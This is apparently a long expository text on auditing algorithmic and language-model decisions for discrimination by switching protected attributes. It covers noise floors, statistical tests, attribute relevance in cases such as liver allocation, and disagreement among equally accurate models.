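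Keita and colleagues measured how much of a gap comes from wording alone. They took 2,484 public CVs without names and wrote twelve versions of each, one for every combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups, keeping the work history, education and skills the same. The men's versions described applicants with words like "decisive", and the women's with words like "empathetic". One applicant is a "technical lead" as a man and a "people manager" as a woman. These choices reflect how people tend to describe men and women, but an employer could reasonably pay a technical lead and a people manager differently.

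Five models then estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. The male version had a higher average salary estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by between 0.98 and 2.82 percent. To find out why, Keita and colleagues also paired the male name, title and pronouns with the female wording, and the reverse, for 300 CVs. The table shows how much each part raised the estimate when the model played the ordinary recruiter.

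| Model | Male name, title and pronouns | Male wording | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (not significant) | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

In the expert role, the male name and pronouns made a significant difference only for Llama, while male wording in the adjectives and job descriptions raised the salary for all four models. An auditor who switched only names and pronouns would have found no significant difference in GPT-4o-mini, and one who switched everything would have mistaken the effect of the wording for an effect of sex.

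When a language model writes the second CV, the auditor has less control over what changes. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (2026), Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, most of whom work at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, have a model write a neutral CV and then nine versions of it. They instruct the model to keep the skills and experience and change only the signs of identity. But each version changes several things at once. One describes an older woman who lives far from the job and speaks English as well as French, and English may itself be a qualification.

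One study checks for altered qualifications by comparing how well each version of a CV and the neutral CV match the job description. But its ranking system uses the same match score to place candidates, so a lower score could mean either that the rewrite weakened the CV or that the system penalised the group. It would be better to have someone compare the skills and experience on the two CVs without seeing the rest.

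### Flips on a shortlist

Software that ranks applicants never approves or rejects anyone, so an auditor needs another definition of a flip. Yashwant and colleagues count a flip when an applicant enters or leaves the top ten. In their worked example, 100 applicants compete for each of five jobs, and the nine versions had flip rates of 1.6 to 3.2 percent, within the 5 percent they allow for a pass.

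These flip rates understate how much the shortlists change. A top ten always has ten places, so each applicant who drops out is replaced, and half of all flips are departures. With 500 applicants, a rate of 3.2 percent is 16 flips, 8 of which are people losing a place. The five jobs have only 50 places in total, so 16 percent of the shortlisted applicants lost theirs. A flip rate of 5 percent would replace a quarter of the shortlisted applicants, although the same audit's separate measure of how many people keep their places would show that.

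The design's rankings also cannot reveal a penalty applied equally to every member of a group. Yashwant and colleagues rank each version only against the same version of everyone else, so in the test of the older woman, all 100 applicants become older women. If the software took ten points off every woman's score, the order would not change and no decision would flip. Only the audit's separate comparison of average scores could reveal the penalty, and in this example those averages hardly moved. A test closer to real hiring would change one applicant's CV, leave the other 99 alone and check whether she keeps her place.

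### Names compared with credentials

*When Names Change Verdicts* tests name switches alongside other changes that it treats as irrelevant to a decision. Its 3,000 invented cases cover ten fields, including hiring, lending, sentencing and medical care. Some pairs change a name, such as James Smith to Jamal Washington. Others change the source of a claim, such as from a Harvard study to a community college study, or rephrase a fact, such as a 95 percent survival rate as a 5 percent death rate. Across 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, name and identity switches flipped 2.2 percent of decisions, credential switches 5.8 percent and rephrasing 5.0 percent.

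Credentials mattered most in finance, where switching them changed 22.6 percent of decisions. This is not obviously a fault. One pair attributes the same company analysis first to "JP Morgan's top analyst" and then to an amateur investor's blog, and a sensible reader might trust the first more, but there is a much stronger case for ignoring a name.

The 2.2 percent figure is partly reassuring. In a control test, changes as trivial as a comma or a synonym flipped about 5 percent of decisions, so these models showed no sign of reacting to names beyond their ordinary inconsistency. But each model judged only about 300 of the 3,000 cases in the main test, and only about 100 of those involved identity. Claude Opus 4.6 had no identity flips, but zero out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) allows much finer measurements because it uses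 48,048 pairs of male and female CVs for each model, spread over 24,024 job advertisements.

### Which group comes out ahead

The audits disagree about whom language models favour. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by An and colleagues in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 CVs and gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), apparently an earlier version of that work, a program built CVs for entry-level applicants by drawing experience, education and skills at random from realistic distributions, and the model scored each from 0 to 100. Black and White women scored higher than White men with similar records, while Black men scored lower. Like Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, this design measures a difference between averages and gives no flip rate.

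*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that the result can depend on how realistic the test is. Earlier work had suggested that telling a model not to discriminate removed its bias. Karvonen and Marks added details that a real employer would include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page and an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points despite the instruction not to discriminate, in models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. According to Keita and colleagues, the differences favoured Black and female candidates.

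| Audit | What the model decides | Who comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|
| *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* | score for a CV | women; White men over Black men |
| *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* | rating of an applicant | Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants over White ones, moderately |
| Karvonen and Marks | whether to interview | Black and female applicants |
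| Keita and colleagues | salary estimate | men |

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the models being asked different questions. A model asked to estimate a salary may be predicting what employers pay, and men earn more on average. Choosing whom to interview doesn't involve predicting pay, and developers may have trained the model to avoid anything that looks like bias against women or minorities. The same model could then recommend more women for interview and still suggest lower salaries for them.

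How selective the model is also matters. If it recommends almost everyone, a small preference for one group changes hardly any decisions, just as the bank's six points for men made no difference to applicants far from the threshold. If it is told to accept only the top 10 percent, many more good applicants are close to the line. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* reports near parity between groups when the bar for hiring was low and some disparities when it was higher, which fits this explanation, though the estimates are imprecise. The instruction can matter even without a cut-off. When Keita and colleagues told their models to base the salary on the name alone, but still showed them the whole CV, the gap between men and women widened in eight of ten combinations.

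Test design doesn't explain all the differences in results, because the triage models disagreed even when given the same patients and instructions. Telling them to ignore demographics also had mixed effects. DeepSeek's flips disfavored women almost as much as before, at a ratio of 2.12, while Gemini's ratio fell from 1.34 to 1.10 with no change in its flip rate. Ethnic differences also vary by model. In Keita and colleagues' ordinary-recruiter test, 19 of 30 comparisons between ethnic groups showed a significant salary difference for GPT-3.5, and none did for Llama. A hospital or employer that wants to know how its software treats people therefore has to test that model with the instructions and cut-off it uses.

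## How many flips would occur without any discrimination?

Some of the triage models changed a patient's urgency level about as often when the two files in a pair were identical as when the patient's sex differed. An auditor therefore can't read a flip rate as bias without knowing the noise floor, which is the flip rate when nothing relevant has changed. The bank's points rule has a noise floor of zero because the same file always gets the same score. Other tests have a higher noise floor because a language model may answer the same question differently on two runs, an approximate matching method may pair people badly, or two small groups may differ by chance.

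### Asking the same question twice

A language model writes its answer in small pieces. At each step it computes the probabilities of the possible next pieces, and the software usually draws one at random. A borderline patient can therefore get "admit" on one run and "discharge" on the next.

*Instability Floors* measured how often decisions flip when a clinical agent, a language model that works through a case in steps, reruns the same case. The agent rated an invented patient's urgency, ordered tests, received the results, decided on admission and intensive care, prescribed drugs and wrote up the case. The study recorded six yes-or-no decisions for each of 16 patients and ran every case ten times with identical wording. Ten runs make 45 pairs, which gives 16 × 6 × 45 = 4,320 comparisons. The decision differed in 374 of them, or 8.7 percent.

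Nearly all of this disagreement came from a few contested decisions. In 75 of the 96 combinations of patient and decision, all ten runs agreed. The disagreement rate was 2.2 percent for moving a patient to intensive care, 14.2 percent for admission and 17.9 percent for adding a caution about controlled drugs. The prompt gave no criteria for that caution, so the vague question may have caused some of the disagreement.

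Across six models, the floor ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent, so the fixed 5 percent allowance that some audits use would be too high for some systems and too low for others. Model size did not predict the floor, since the models with the lowest and highest floors were both small and nearly the same size. The number of patients also matters. An earlier run with only four patients had put the first model's floor at 13.6 percent.

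Auditors can reduce the floor by setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always takes the most probable continuation. This eliminated disagreement in three of the four models that the researchers ran on their own computer, and cut it from 23.8 to 2.7 percent in the fourth. A model on a commercial service still disagreed with itself in 2.3 percent of comparisons, down from about 10 percent at temperature 1. Such services process many customers' requests in batches, and the rounding in their arithmetic depends on what else is in the batch, which can change the result when two continuations are almost equally probable. Running a model locally doesn't guarantee stability either. Morla and colleagues sent three identical requests at temperature 0 to a model on their own machine and got two different decisions.

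Another method is to run each case several times and take the majority decision. With five runs per vote, the first model's floor fell from 8.7 to 5.3 percent. Voting works well when the model usually gives the same decision. If the model outputs yes 90 percent of the time, two single runs disagree 18 percent of the time, but two five-run majorities disagree less than 2 percent of the time. If it outputs yes half the time, both rates are 50 percent.

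Both methods also change the system under test. If a hospital runs its agent once per patient at the default temperature, an audit at temperature 0 tests a system that the hospital doesn't use. At temperature 0, a simple yes-or-no decision always flips when the switch moves the probability of "yes" from 0.49 to 0.51, but never when it moves it from 0.60 to 0.90. *Instability Floors* therefore recommends using the deployed system's settings both for the audit and for measuring the floor.

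### Flips that come from matching

Matching methods can produce flips without discrimination, even when the classifier always gives the same answer for the same input. Suppose a bank looks only at income, men and women have the same distribution of incomes, and an auditor pairs 100 women with 100 men by income rank. The bank will rarely approve exactly as many women as men in these samples, and each extra approval in one group produces a flip. If the bank approves about half of all applicants, chance alone will produce between five and six flips per 100 pairs on average. With 10,000 people in each group, the expected rate falls to about 0.6 percent.

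Black and colleagues checked how many flips their transport map produces when there is no discrimination to find. They generated two groups of 10,000 points each. The classifier used three features that had the same distribution in both groups, and it did not receive three others that differed between the groups. To make the check harder, they trained the classifier on random labels. This gave it an irregular boundary between approval and rejection, so small matching errors could easily change a decision.

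The map flipped 167 of about 5,300 people whom the classifier had approved and 148 of about 4,700 whom it had rejected, for a total of 315 in 10,000, or about 3 percent. (*FlipTest* describes each figure as about 3 percent of the data, but the appendix shows that each is 3 percent of its own category.) The difference between 167 and 148 is about what chance would produce if flips were equally likely in either direction. The hiring model that rewarded long hair produced 1,930 flips among 10,000 women, far more than we would expect from matching errors based on this check.

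The 3 percent doesn't carry over to other datasets, though. The check used 10,000 people per group and smooth, bell-shaped data, while the map for high-risk people in Chicago was fitted with fewer than 700 White people. An auditor can measure how many flips noise alone produces in their own data by splitting one group, say the women, into two random halves, running the whole method on them, and counting the flips.

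### What a real effect adds to the flip rate

Even a large effect of the protected attribute may add very little to the flip rate, so subtracting the noise floor from the flip rate can understate discrimination.

Suppose a language model approves a particular application with probability p when it comes from a woman and q when it comes from a man, and each run is independent. Two runs on the woman's version disagree if the answers are yes then no, or no then yes. The noise floor for her version is therefore 2p(1 − p), and for the man's version it is 2q(1 − q). The switch test runs each version once, so the chance of a flip is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Multiplying out gives

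flip rate = p + q − 2pq

average of the two floors = p + q − p² − q²

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves p² − 2pq + q², which is (q − p)². So

expected flip rate = average noise floor of the two versions + (change in probability)²

Suppose the model approves the application 50 percent of the time when the applicant is a woman and 60 percent of the time when the applicant is a man. The floors are 0.50 and 0.48, which average 0.49. The expected flip rate is that average plus the square of the difference in approval probability, or 0.49 + 0.10² = 0.50. A ten-point advantage for men therefore adds one point to the flip rate. *Instability Floors* concludes from this identity that a flip rate within the floor is not evidence of fairness.

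An auditor who reruns only the original files may see something stranger. Each row of this table has a ten-point advantage for men.

| Approval as a woman | Approval as a man | Floor, woman's version | Floor, man's version | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 50% | 48% | 50% |
| 60% | 70% | 48% | 42% | 46% |
| 0% | 10% | 0% | 18% | 10% |

In the middle row, the flip rate is lower than the floor for the woman's version, although the model favours men. In the bottom row, the model always rejected the woman's version, so the floor is zero and every flip is visible. Flip rates therefore detect effects better on decisions the model was sure about than on borderline ones, where discrimination is often easiest to hide.

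A study of pain treatment shows that a flip rate alone can be weak evidence of discrimination. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models in 24 configurations. The models rated the pain of invented patients and judged whether they should get an opioid. The patients were White, Black, Hispanic or Asian men and women, identified in their files by a label or a name. Changing a patient's identity altered the answer more often than a rerun did, by a median of 0.5 percentage points and at most 4.2 points.

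That median does not rule out a sizeable effect. For a yes-or-no decision, a seven-point shift in probability in every case would raise the flip rate by only about half a point (0.07² ≈ 0.005). Young and Matthews also tested signed differences, and none of their 1,386 comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests across the whole study. On 50 cases written by clinicians, pain ratings for any group differed from those for White men by at most 0.17 on a scale of 0 to 10. The evidence on opioids was less precise, and in 9 of 238 comparisons they could not rule out a difference of more than ten points in how often the model offered an opioid. Six differences were significant when they corrected only within a single configuration, and all six favoured Black patients.

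The identity assumes independent runs, but some services let an auditor set a seed, a number that fixes the random draws. If the auditor uses the same seed for both versions of a file, the two runs share much of their randomness, and the flip rate can fall below the floor. For the model Gemma 3, switching a labelled race or sex changed the opioid decision in 5.7 percent of pairs that shared a seed and 19.3 percent of pairs that did not. Rerunning an unchanged file with a new seed changed the decision in 17.9 percent of cases. The 5.7 and 17.9 percent figures are not comparable, because only the first comes from pairs that shared a seed.

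In an ideal case, a single random number between 0 and 1 would decide each application, and the model would approve if the number fell below its probability of approval. If two versions with approval probabilities of 50 and 60 percent shared the same number, their decisions would differ only when it fell between 0.50 and 0.60. The flip rate would then be 10 percent, which is the effect of the switch with no added noise. Real models don't reach this ideal because they make many random draws for each application. Young and Matthews found that sharing a seed brought no benefit in 11 of the 22 configurations that accepted a seed, including all those that reasoned at length before answering.

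### Testing the direction of the flips

The direction of the flips is much more informative than their number. In the example with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.60, flips favouring men occur with probability 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30, and flips favouring women with probability 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20. The net flip rate is 0.10, which equals the ten-point advantage. The two are always equal, because q(1 − p) − p(1 − q) = q − p.

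Random flips are as likely to favour men as women, however noisy the model is. So McNemar's test, which Joshi used on the reoffending classifiers, needs only one run of each version and no estimate of the noise floor.

Suppose an auditor submits 100 applications to a language model, once as a woman's and once as a man's.

| | Approved as a man | Rejected as a man |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved as a woman** | 58 | 1 |
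| **Rejected as a woman** | 7 | 34 |

Eight decisions flipped, seven in men's favour and one in women's. The test asks how often eight coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 7 to 1. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible sequences. One has no heads and eight have exactly one head, and doubling to include the opposite splits gives

p = 2 × (1 + 8)/256 = 0.070

This result isn't quite significant at the usual 0.05 level. If the eight flips had split 4 to 4, the flip rate would still be 8 percent, but p would be 1. If 70 flips had gone one way and 10 the other, chance would be an extremely unlikely explanation.

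Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, argue that this exact version is too cautious. A test at the 0.05 standard should raise a false alarm in up to 5 percent of cases where there is no effect, but the exact version did so in only about 2 percent on average. They prefer the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. Its false-alarm rate never exceeded 5 percent across 9,595 scenarios. In the example, it gives 2 × (1 + 4)/256 = 0.039, which is significant. An auditor should choose the version before seeing the results, since the choice can determine whether a small test reaches significance.

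With very few flips, the test can't reach a verdict at all. Five flips in the same direction give an exact p of 0.0625, so an auditor using the exact version needs at least six. A common planning formula gives the number of files required to detect an effect 80 percent of the time. If D is the expected flip rate and N the net flip rate, it is

files = [(1.96 × √D + 0.84 × √(D − N²)) / N]²

| Approval as a woman | Approval as a man | Flip rate | Net flip rate | Files needed |
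|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 50% | 10% | 390 |
| 50% | 55% | 50% | 5% | 1,566 |
| 5% | 15% | 18.5% | 10% | 143 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many files. Testing a noisier model also takes more files, because its random flips make it harder to detect the ones that the switch causes.

*Instability Floors* reports simulations of the same test using the clinical agent's own probabilities. The researchers raised the probability of each decision by ten percentage points. With 16 patients, the exact test almost never detected the change. It detected the change 44 percent of the time with 100 patients and 94 percent with 300. The actual average increase was probably closer to seven points, because a decision that was already certain couldn't become more likely.

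### Effects that cancel

Effects in opposite directions can cancel in a signed test, however many files the auditor runs. Triage software might rate women as less urgent than men for chest pain but more urgent for abdominal pain. In the simulations, the researchers raised the probabilities in half the cases by ten points and lowered them by ten points in the other half. With 300 patients, the test detected an effect only 5.2 percent of the time, about the false-alarm rate of an accurate test. The flip rate was 11.7 percent, nearly the same as the 12.2 percent when every effect ran in one direction.

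An auditor who suspects this can test each type of case separately, as long as they choose the types before looking at the results. Otherwise, women will seem to fare badly in some type of case just by chance.

If nobody knows which files the attribute affects, the auditor has to estimate the effect on each file by running both versions many times. Ten runs of each of the 16 patients took 800 requests to the model, and ten runs can't reliably distinguish approval rates of 50 and 60 percent for one file. That would take about 385 runs of each version. For a borderline file, an auditor can therefore learn little from one run, or even ten, about whether the applicant was unlucky or the model treated her differently because of her sex.

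### Comparing six groups at once

Comparing six groups inflates gaps in scores as well as flip counts, even if the auditor has measured the noise. Morla and colleagues found this error in their own work. Their benchmark, AgentFairBench, gives a language model invented job applications, loan applications and medical cases, each under six kinds of name (White, Black and Hispanic, each male and female). The model returns a decision and a score.

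In an early draft, they compared the gap between the highest and lowest of each file's six scores with the difference between two runs of an unchanged file. The gap between groups was about 2.4 times as large, which they interpreted as substantial disparity.

Two fair dice differ by 1.9 on average, while the highest and lowest of six fair dice differ by 4.1, because more rolls give more chances of an extreme one. For scores that vary in a bell curve, the average gap between the highest and lowest of six groups is 2.25 times the gap between two. The factor is 1.5 for three groups and 2.73 for ten. Most of the 2.4 was therefore an artefact of the number of groups.

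To correct the comparison, Morla and colleagues used repeated runs to estimate how far apart six scores would be if the names made no difference, then divided the observed gap by that estimate. They collected 7,909 decisions from four models, three from Anthropic and one from Meta. Under the old comparison, 32 of the 40 combinations of model, task and prompt style had a ratio above 1. After the correction, 10 did.

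The corrected ratio also has a weakness, because it divides by the model's noise, which can be close to zero. Meta's model, Llama 3.1 8B, ran at temperature 0 and hardly varied. In 11 of the 34 combinations in the final analysis, the noise was so close to zero that the ratio was meaningless or undefined. In the other 23, the median ratio was 0.88. Two of these had ratios reliably above 1, but the same groups did not consistently come out ahead from file to file in either one.

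Morla and colleagues used a separate test to check for a consistent order among the groups. If names make no difference, each of a file's six scores was equally likely to go to any of the six groups. They therefore shuffled the scores among the groups within each file 10,000 times and counted how often the group averages were as far apart as the real ones. After they corrected for the number of tests, four combinations remained significant, all in hiring. In all four, applicants with White male names had the lowest average score, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest group. In one, Anthropic's Sonnet model advanced 50.0 percent of applicants with White male names and 64.6 percent of those with Black female names.

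Some evidence suggests this effect is real. White male names also came last in a second set of 12 job applications, which Morla and colleagues wrote later, and one of the four combinations involved Meta's model. But the hiring test used only 24 applications and five names per group, so particular names could be responsible. Morla and colleagues say the direction of the effect is the finding they would most expect a replication to overturn.

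Their null results also don't rule out smaller effects. In hiring, the test would have detected a shift of 0.8 times the model's random variation 98 percent of the time, but a shift of half that variation only 66 percent of the time. To detect the smaller shift, they recommend using 36 files with three runs of each version. The four significant combinations all had corrected ratios below 1, so an auditor who looked only at the size of the gap would have dismissed them as noise.

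## What does a flip show about the person it concerns?

The bank that adds six points for men rejected a woman who earns 45 thousand, and it would have approved the same file with "male" in the entry for sex. Its classifier always gives the same file the same answer, and the auditor changed nothing else, so her recorded sex certainly made the difference.

That is the most a flip can prove. She was five points short, and another 5 thousand in income would also have got her the loan, so sex was not the only thing that decided the outcome. The flip doesn't show where the six points came from, since a programmer may have typed them in or training may have produced them from past loans. The result also holds only for this classifier at this threshold.

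With other methods, the auditor can claim less.

| How the auditor made the comparison | What a flip shows about a rejected woman |
|---|---|
| Attribute-only switch, classifier that never varies | The bank would have approved her file if it had recorded her as a man |
| Causal model | The bank would have approved her as a man, if the equations are right |
| Matched man | The bank approved a man who resembles her on the features the auditor chose |
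| Attribute-only switch, language model | One run rejected her file and one run approved the man's version |

Kusner and colleagues relate counterfactual fairness to actual causation, which concerns whether sex caused this particular decision rather than whether it tends to affect decisions. A rejected applicant wants to know whether it caused hers, but with a causal model the answer depends on the assumed pay gap, which can't be determined from her file.

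With a language model, a single flip is weak evidence about one person, because rerunning her own file might have reversed the decision too.

### Closeness to the threshold

The bank's flip rate depends on where it sets the threshold. Suppose it lowers the threshold from 50 to 35 and keeps the bonus. It now approves everyone except the woman with an income of 30 thousand. She has 30 points and would have 36 as a man, so hers is the only decision that flips. The three people whose decisions flipped before now get loans whichever sex the file records. The flip rate has fallen from 30 to 10 percent, although every man still gets six points that no woman gets.

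Under this rule, a decision flips only if the applicant's income is below the threshold by no more than the bonus. The flip rate is the share of applicants in that band, so it depends on how wide the band is and how concentrated applicants are within it.

| Bonus for men | Threshold | Incomes in the band | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50 | 45, 46, 48 | 30% |
| 6 | 35 | 30 | 10% |
| 12 | 50 | 38, 42, 45, 46, 48 | 50% |
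| 12 | 35 | 30 | 10% |

A bank that gives men 12 points and approves at 35 has a third the flip rate of one that gives them 6 points and approves at 50.

In real data, a larger average score shift can also come with fewer flips. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* reports both measures. On the Adult census records, women scored 8.0 points lower on average than they would have with the favoured values for sex, race and age, but only 0.90 percent of all decisions were rejections that those values would have reversed. On the COMPAS records, Black defendants lost only 1.2 points on average, but such rejections made up 2.65 percent of all decisions. This is probably because the Adult classifier approved just 12.8 percent of people, so most of those it rejected were far below the threshold, while the COMPAS classifier gave 60.5 percent a favourable result.

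Shifts can mislead too, because this audit overwrote three attributes at once. It reports that the protected attributes raised men's scores by 7.5 points on average, but men already had the favoured value for sex, so those points must come from race and age.

The audit also ranks decisions by the size of the shift, so that human reviewers can start with the largest. The top 5 percent of decisions included 55 percent of the people who would have advanced with the favoured values, but reviewers would have to read 34 percent of all decisions to find 80 percent of them. Many of these people evidently had small shifts and did not advance because they were close to the cutoff.

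An auditor should therefore report score shifts as well as flips. For the bank, the report would give a shift of six points in favour of men, which measures how heavily the classifier penalises women, and a flip rate of 30 percent, which measures how often sex changed the outcome for these applicants. Six points means little to readers who don't know the scale, so it helps to convert the shift into familiar terms, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did when they equated a White name with eight years of experience. At this bank, being a woman lowers an applicant's score as much as losing 6 thousand in income.

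An auditor can work out the income an applicant needs for approval even if the bank reveals only its decisions. By submitting the same file with steadily higher incomes, the auditor finds that a woman needs 50 thousand to be approved and a man needs 44 thousand. For a language model that answers yes or no, the equivalent of a score shift is the change in the probability of approval, which takes many runs to estimate.

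### When the attribute is relevant

A decision can depend on sex without being wrong. Wang, Phan and colleagues point out in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) that the compulsory military draft in the United States applies to men and not to women. A program that answers questions about who is subject to the draft should therefore change its answer when the sex changes.

American hospitals rank patients waiting for a donated liver with a formula called MELD, which uses blood tests to estimate how likely each patient is to die within three months. Since July 2023, the formula has also added 1.33 points for women. If an auditor switched a woman's recorded sex to male and left her blood tests unchanged, she would lose those points and might move down the queue.

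The points correct a fault in the creatinine test. Creatinine is a waste product of muscle, and doctors use its level in the blood to judge how well the kidneys work. OPTN's *Improving Liver Allocation*, a guide from the network that runs American organ allocation, explains that people with little muscle have low creatinine, which makes their kidneys look healthier than they are. Women tend to have less muscle than men, so the old formula often underestimated women's risk of dying.

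In *Revising the MELD Score to Address Sex-Bias in Liver Transplant Prioritization* (2023), Walter Costa, Gärtner and colleagues measured the effect at a German hospital, where the score ignored sex. For each of 650 women on the list, they replaced her creatinine level with that of a man of the same age whose kidneys worked equally well. This raised 72 women, about three in ten of those who had scored between 15 and 20, from below 20 points to at least 20, roughly the typical score at which German patients receive a liver. No woman moved the other way.

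This is a causal switch, like the one that added 8 thousand to women's incomes, but its equation comes from medical research on kidney function instead of an assumed pay gap. The researchers also tried the newer American formula, and decisions still flipped, but no longer all against women. When they scored each woman as a woman and then as her male equivalent, 41 women rose to 20 or above as men and 23 fell below it.

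Using group membership can also correct for records that are less reliable for one group. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied ten-year bowel cancer risk in 77,836 adults in the southern United States. White participants who reported a family history of the disease had 1.74 times the odds of developing it compared with those who did not. Among Black participants, the odds were about the same with or without a reported history (a ratio of 0.98). A likely reason is that clinics asked Black patients about family history less often, or that the patients did not know theirs.

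An algorithm that ignores race treats "no recorded family history" as equal evidence of low risk for everyone. It underestimated the risk for Black participants, who were 69.1 percent of all participants but 66.1 percent of those it placed in the riskier half. Including race raised their share of that half to 74.4 percent. Accuracy improved only slightly, but if a clinic used the new ranking to offer screening, more Black patients would get it. Switching only the race attribute from Black to White would flip some of these decisions, and each flip would identify a Black patient who would have been judged less urgent if White.

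### Still judged by the group

The main objection to such adjustments is that they judge a person by the average of a group. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* describes concerns that this is racial profiling and that using race as a predictor makes a social category look biological.

The liver formula illustrates the objection. A muscular woman gets the 1.33 points even though her creatinine is a fair guide to her kidney function, while a slightly built man gets none even though his creatinine is not a fair guide to his. Body size also matters in other ways. For example, a small patient may need a small liver. Tanaka, Shane and Lai (2025) studied 60,159 American candidates in *Sex and body size disparities under MELD 3.0* and found that the difference in transplant rates between men and women disappeared once they adjusted for height.

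The new points may also have achieved less than their designers hoped. Tanaka and colleagues found that women's access to transplants improved at first relative to men's, but that the gain faded. Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation* that the change failed to close the gap in waiting-list survival, though in their unadjusted figures the gap in 180-day survival narrowed from about 1.0 to 0.5 percentage points.

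OPTN leaves the decision about whose entry reads "female" to the transplant programme in consultation with the patient, and gives hormone therapy as one reason the entry may differ from the patient's birth sex. Duong, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Reply*, found 96 such cases among 28,479 new adult candidates. Trans men had a median score of 16 when they joined the list, and trans women had 21. They suggest that trans men may be at a disadvantage, but the 1.33 points alone cannot explain a five-point gap, and the groups were small.

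Walter Costa and colleagues cite two doctors who would replace the sex adjustment with a measurement of muscle. This seems best where practical, because it corrects the test for each patient and would also help the slightly built man. A better measurement isn't always available. Zink and colleagues could separate patients who answered "don't know" about their family history from those who answered "no", but family history still predicted cancer better for White participants. In such a case, leaving out race harms mainly Black patients.

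The same test helps with the bank. If its six points reflect a better repayment record among men on average, the bank can look at each applicant's own record. A woman who has always repaid her loans has a strong complaint if the bank uses her sex instead.

Treating every flip as a fault could also make software worse. Wang and colleagues tested ten language models on 16,000 questions about when groups should be treated differently, and found that existing methods for reducing bias may backfire. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models often default to equal treatment because it is the easier rule. Models did better on four sets of such questions when they were made to identify the relevant differences before deciding. Auditors can likewise list the cases in which the attribute is relevant before they run the switch, as Hu, Xue and colleagues did with the Chinese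 criminal cases.

### Similar for the task

Individual fairness, as Dwork and colleagues defined it, requires that two people's chances of approval differ by no more than the distance between them, so a flip is unfair when it breaks this rule. If a language model approves a woman's file 50 percent of the time and the man's version 60 percent of the time, it breaks the rule only if the two versions are less than 0.1 apart. The bank's classifier moves from certain rejection to certain approval, so a flip there breaks the rule unless the two versions are at the maximum distance of 1.

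An auditor who calls every flip unfair therefore assumes that the two versions are alike for the purpose of the decision. That assumption is easy to defend in the loan example. In the liver example, a man and a woman with identical blood tests are not equally ill, since a man as ill as the woman would have a higher creatinine level. A formula that gives different scores to a man and a woman with identical tests may then satisfy individual fairness better than one that gives them the same score.

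Each way of switching the attribute implies a different view of who is alike. Under the attribute-only switch, people are alike if their files match apart from the protected attribute. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction* (2019) explains that, in a causal model, a person is close to the versions of herself that share her background factors, even if their incomes differ. Dwork and colleagues also allow the distance between people to be deliberately adjusted, and compare this to admissions offices adding points to disadvantaged students' test scores.

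Individual fairness also covers many more comparisons than a switch does. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) notes that it applies to all pairs of people, whereas matching considers only the closest ones. The bank approves a woman on 50 thousand and rejects an almost identical woman on 49.9 thousand, but a switch test never compares the two. Any rule with a sharp cut-off treats some near-identical people differently, so Dwork and colleagues let a classifier decide partly by chance, with a probability of approval that rises gradually.

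### Another model, another decision

People near the cut-off might also have received a different decision from another model that was about as accurate. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, calculated how common this is. They start with an ideal classifier that knows each person's true probability of, say, repaying a loan, and approves anyone above 50 percent. They compare it with every other way of deciding the same cases that is at most 2 percentage points less accurate. On average, these alternatives gave a different decision for about 12 percent of people in the German Credit data, 7 percent in Adult and 5 percent in a health dataset of 184,308 people.

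A loss of 2 points in accuracy allows so many changes because decisions near the cut-off cost little to change. Reversing the decision on someone with a 50 percent chance of repaying costs nothing on average, since either answer is equally likely to be right. If her chance is p, the cost is w = |2p − 1|, which is 0.2 at 60 percent and 0.8 at 90 percent. For large datasets, Dai and colleagues show that the share of alternative models that decide her case differently is

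1 / (1 + e^(C × w))

where C depends on the data and on how much accuracy the models may lose. If w is spread evenly from 0 to 1, roughly as in the German Credit data, a loss of 2 points gives a C of about 6.4. About half of the alternative models then disagree about a person at 50 percent, 22 percent about a person at 60 percent, 7 percent at 70 percent and fewer than 1 percent at 90 percent.

These alternatives include patterns of decisions that no ordinary training would produce, so they may exaggerate how much real models differ. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, trained 78 similarly accurate models to predict which people released from Catalan prisons would reoffend. On average, two of the models agreed about 91 percent of people. For about 30 percent of people, at least one model disagreed with the others,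 and most of these people were near the threshold.

Results for medical images vary much more. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 copies of each network that differed only in the random numbers used to start part of the training. The share of images on which at least two copies disagreed ranged from 1.2 percent for one network on blood cells to 50 percent for another on breast ultrasounds. These shares are not comparable with the 9 percent in Catalonia, because a count of any disagreement among 50 models is always at least as high as the average disagreement between two.

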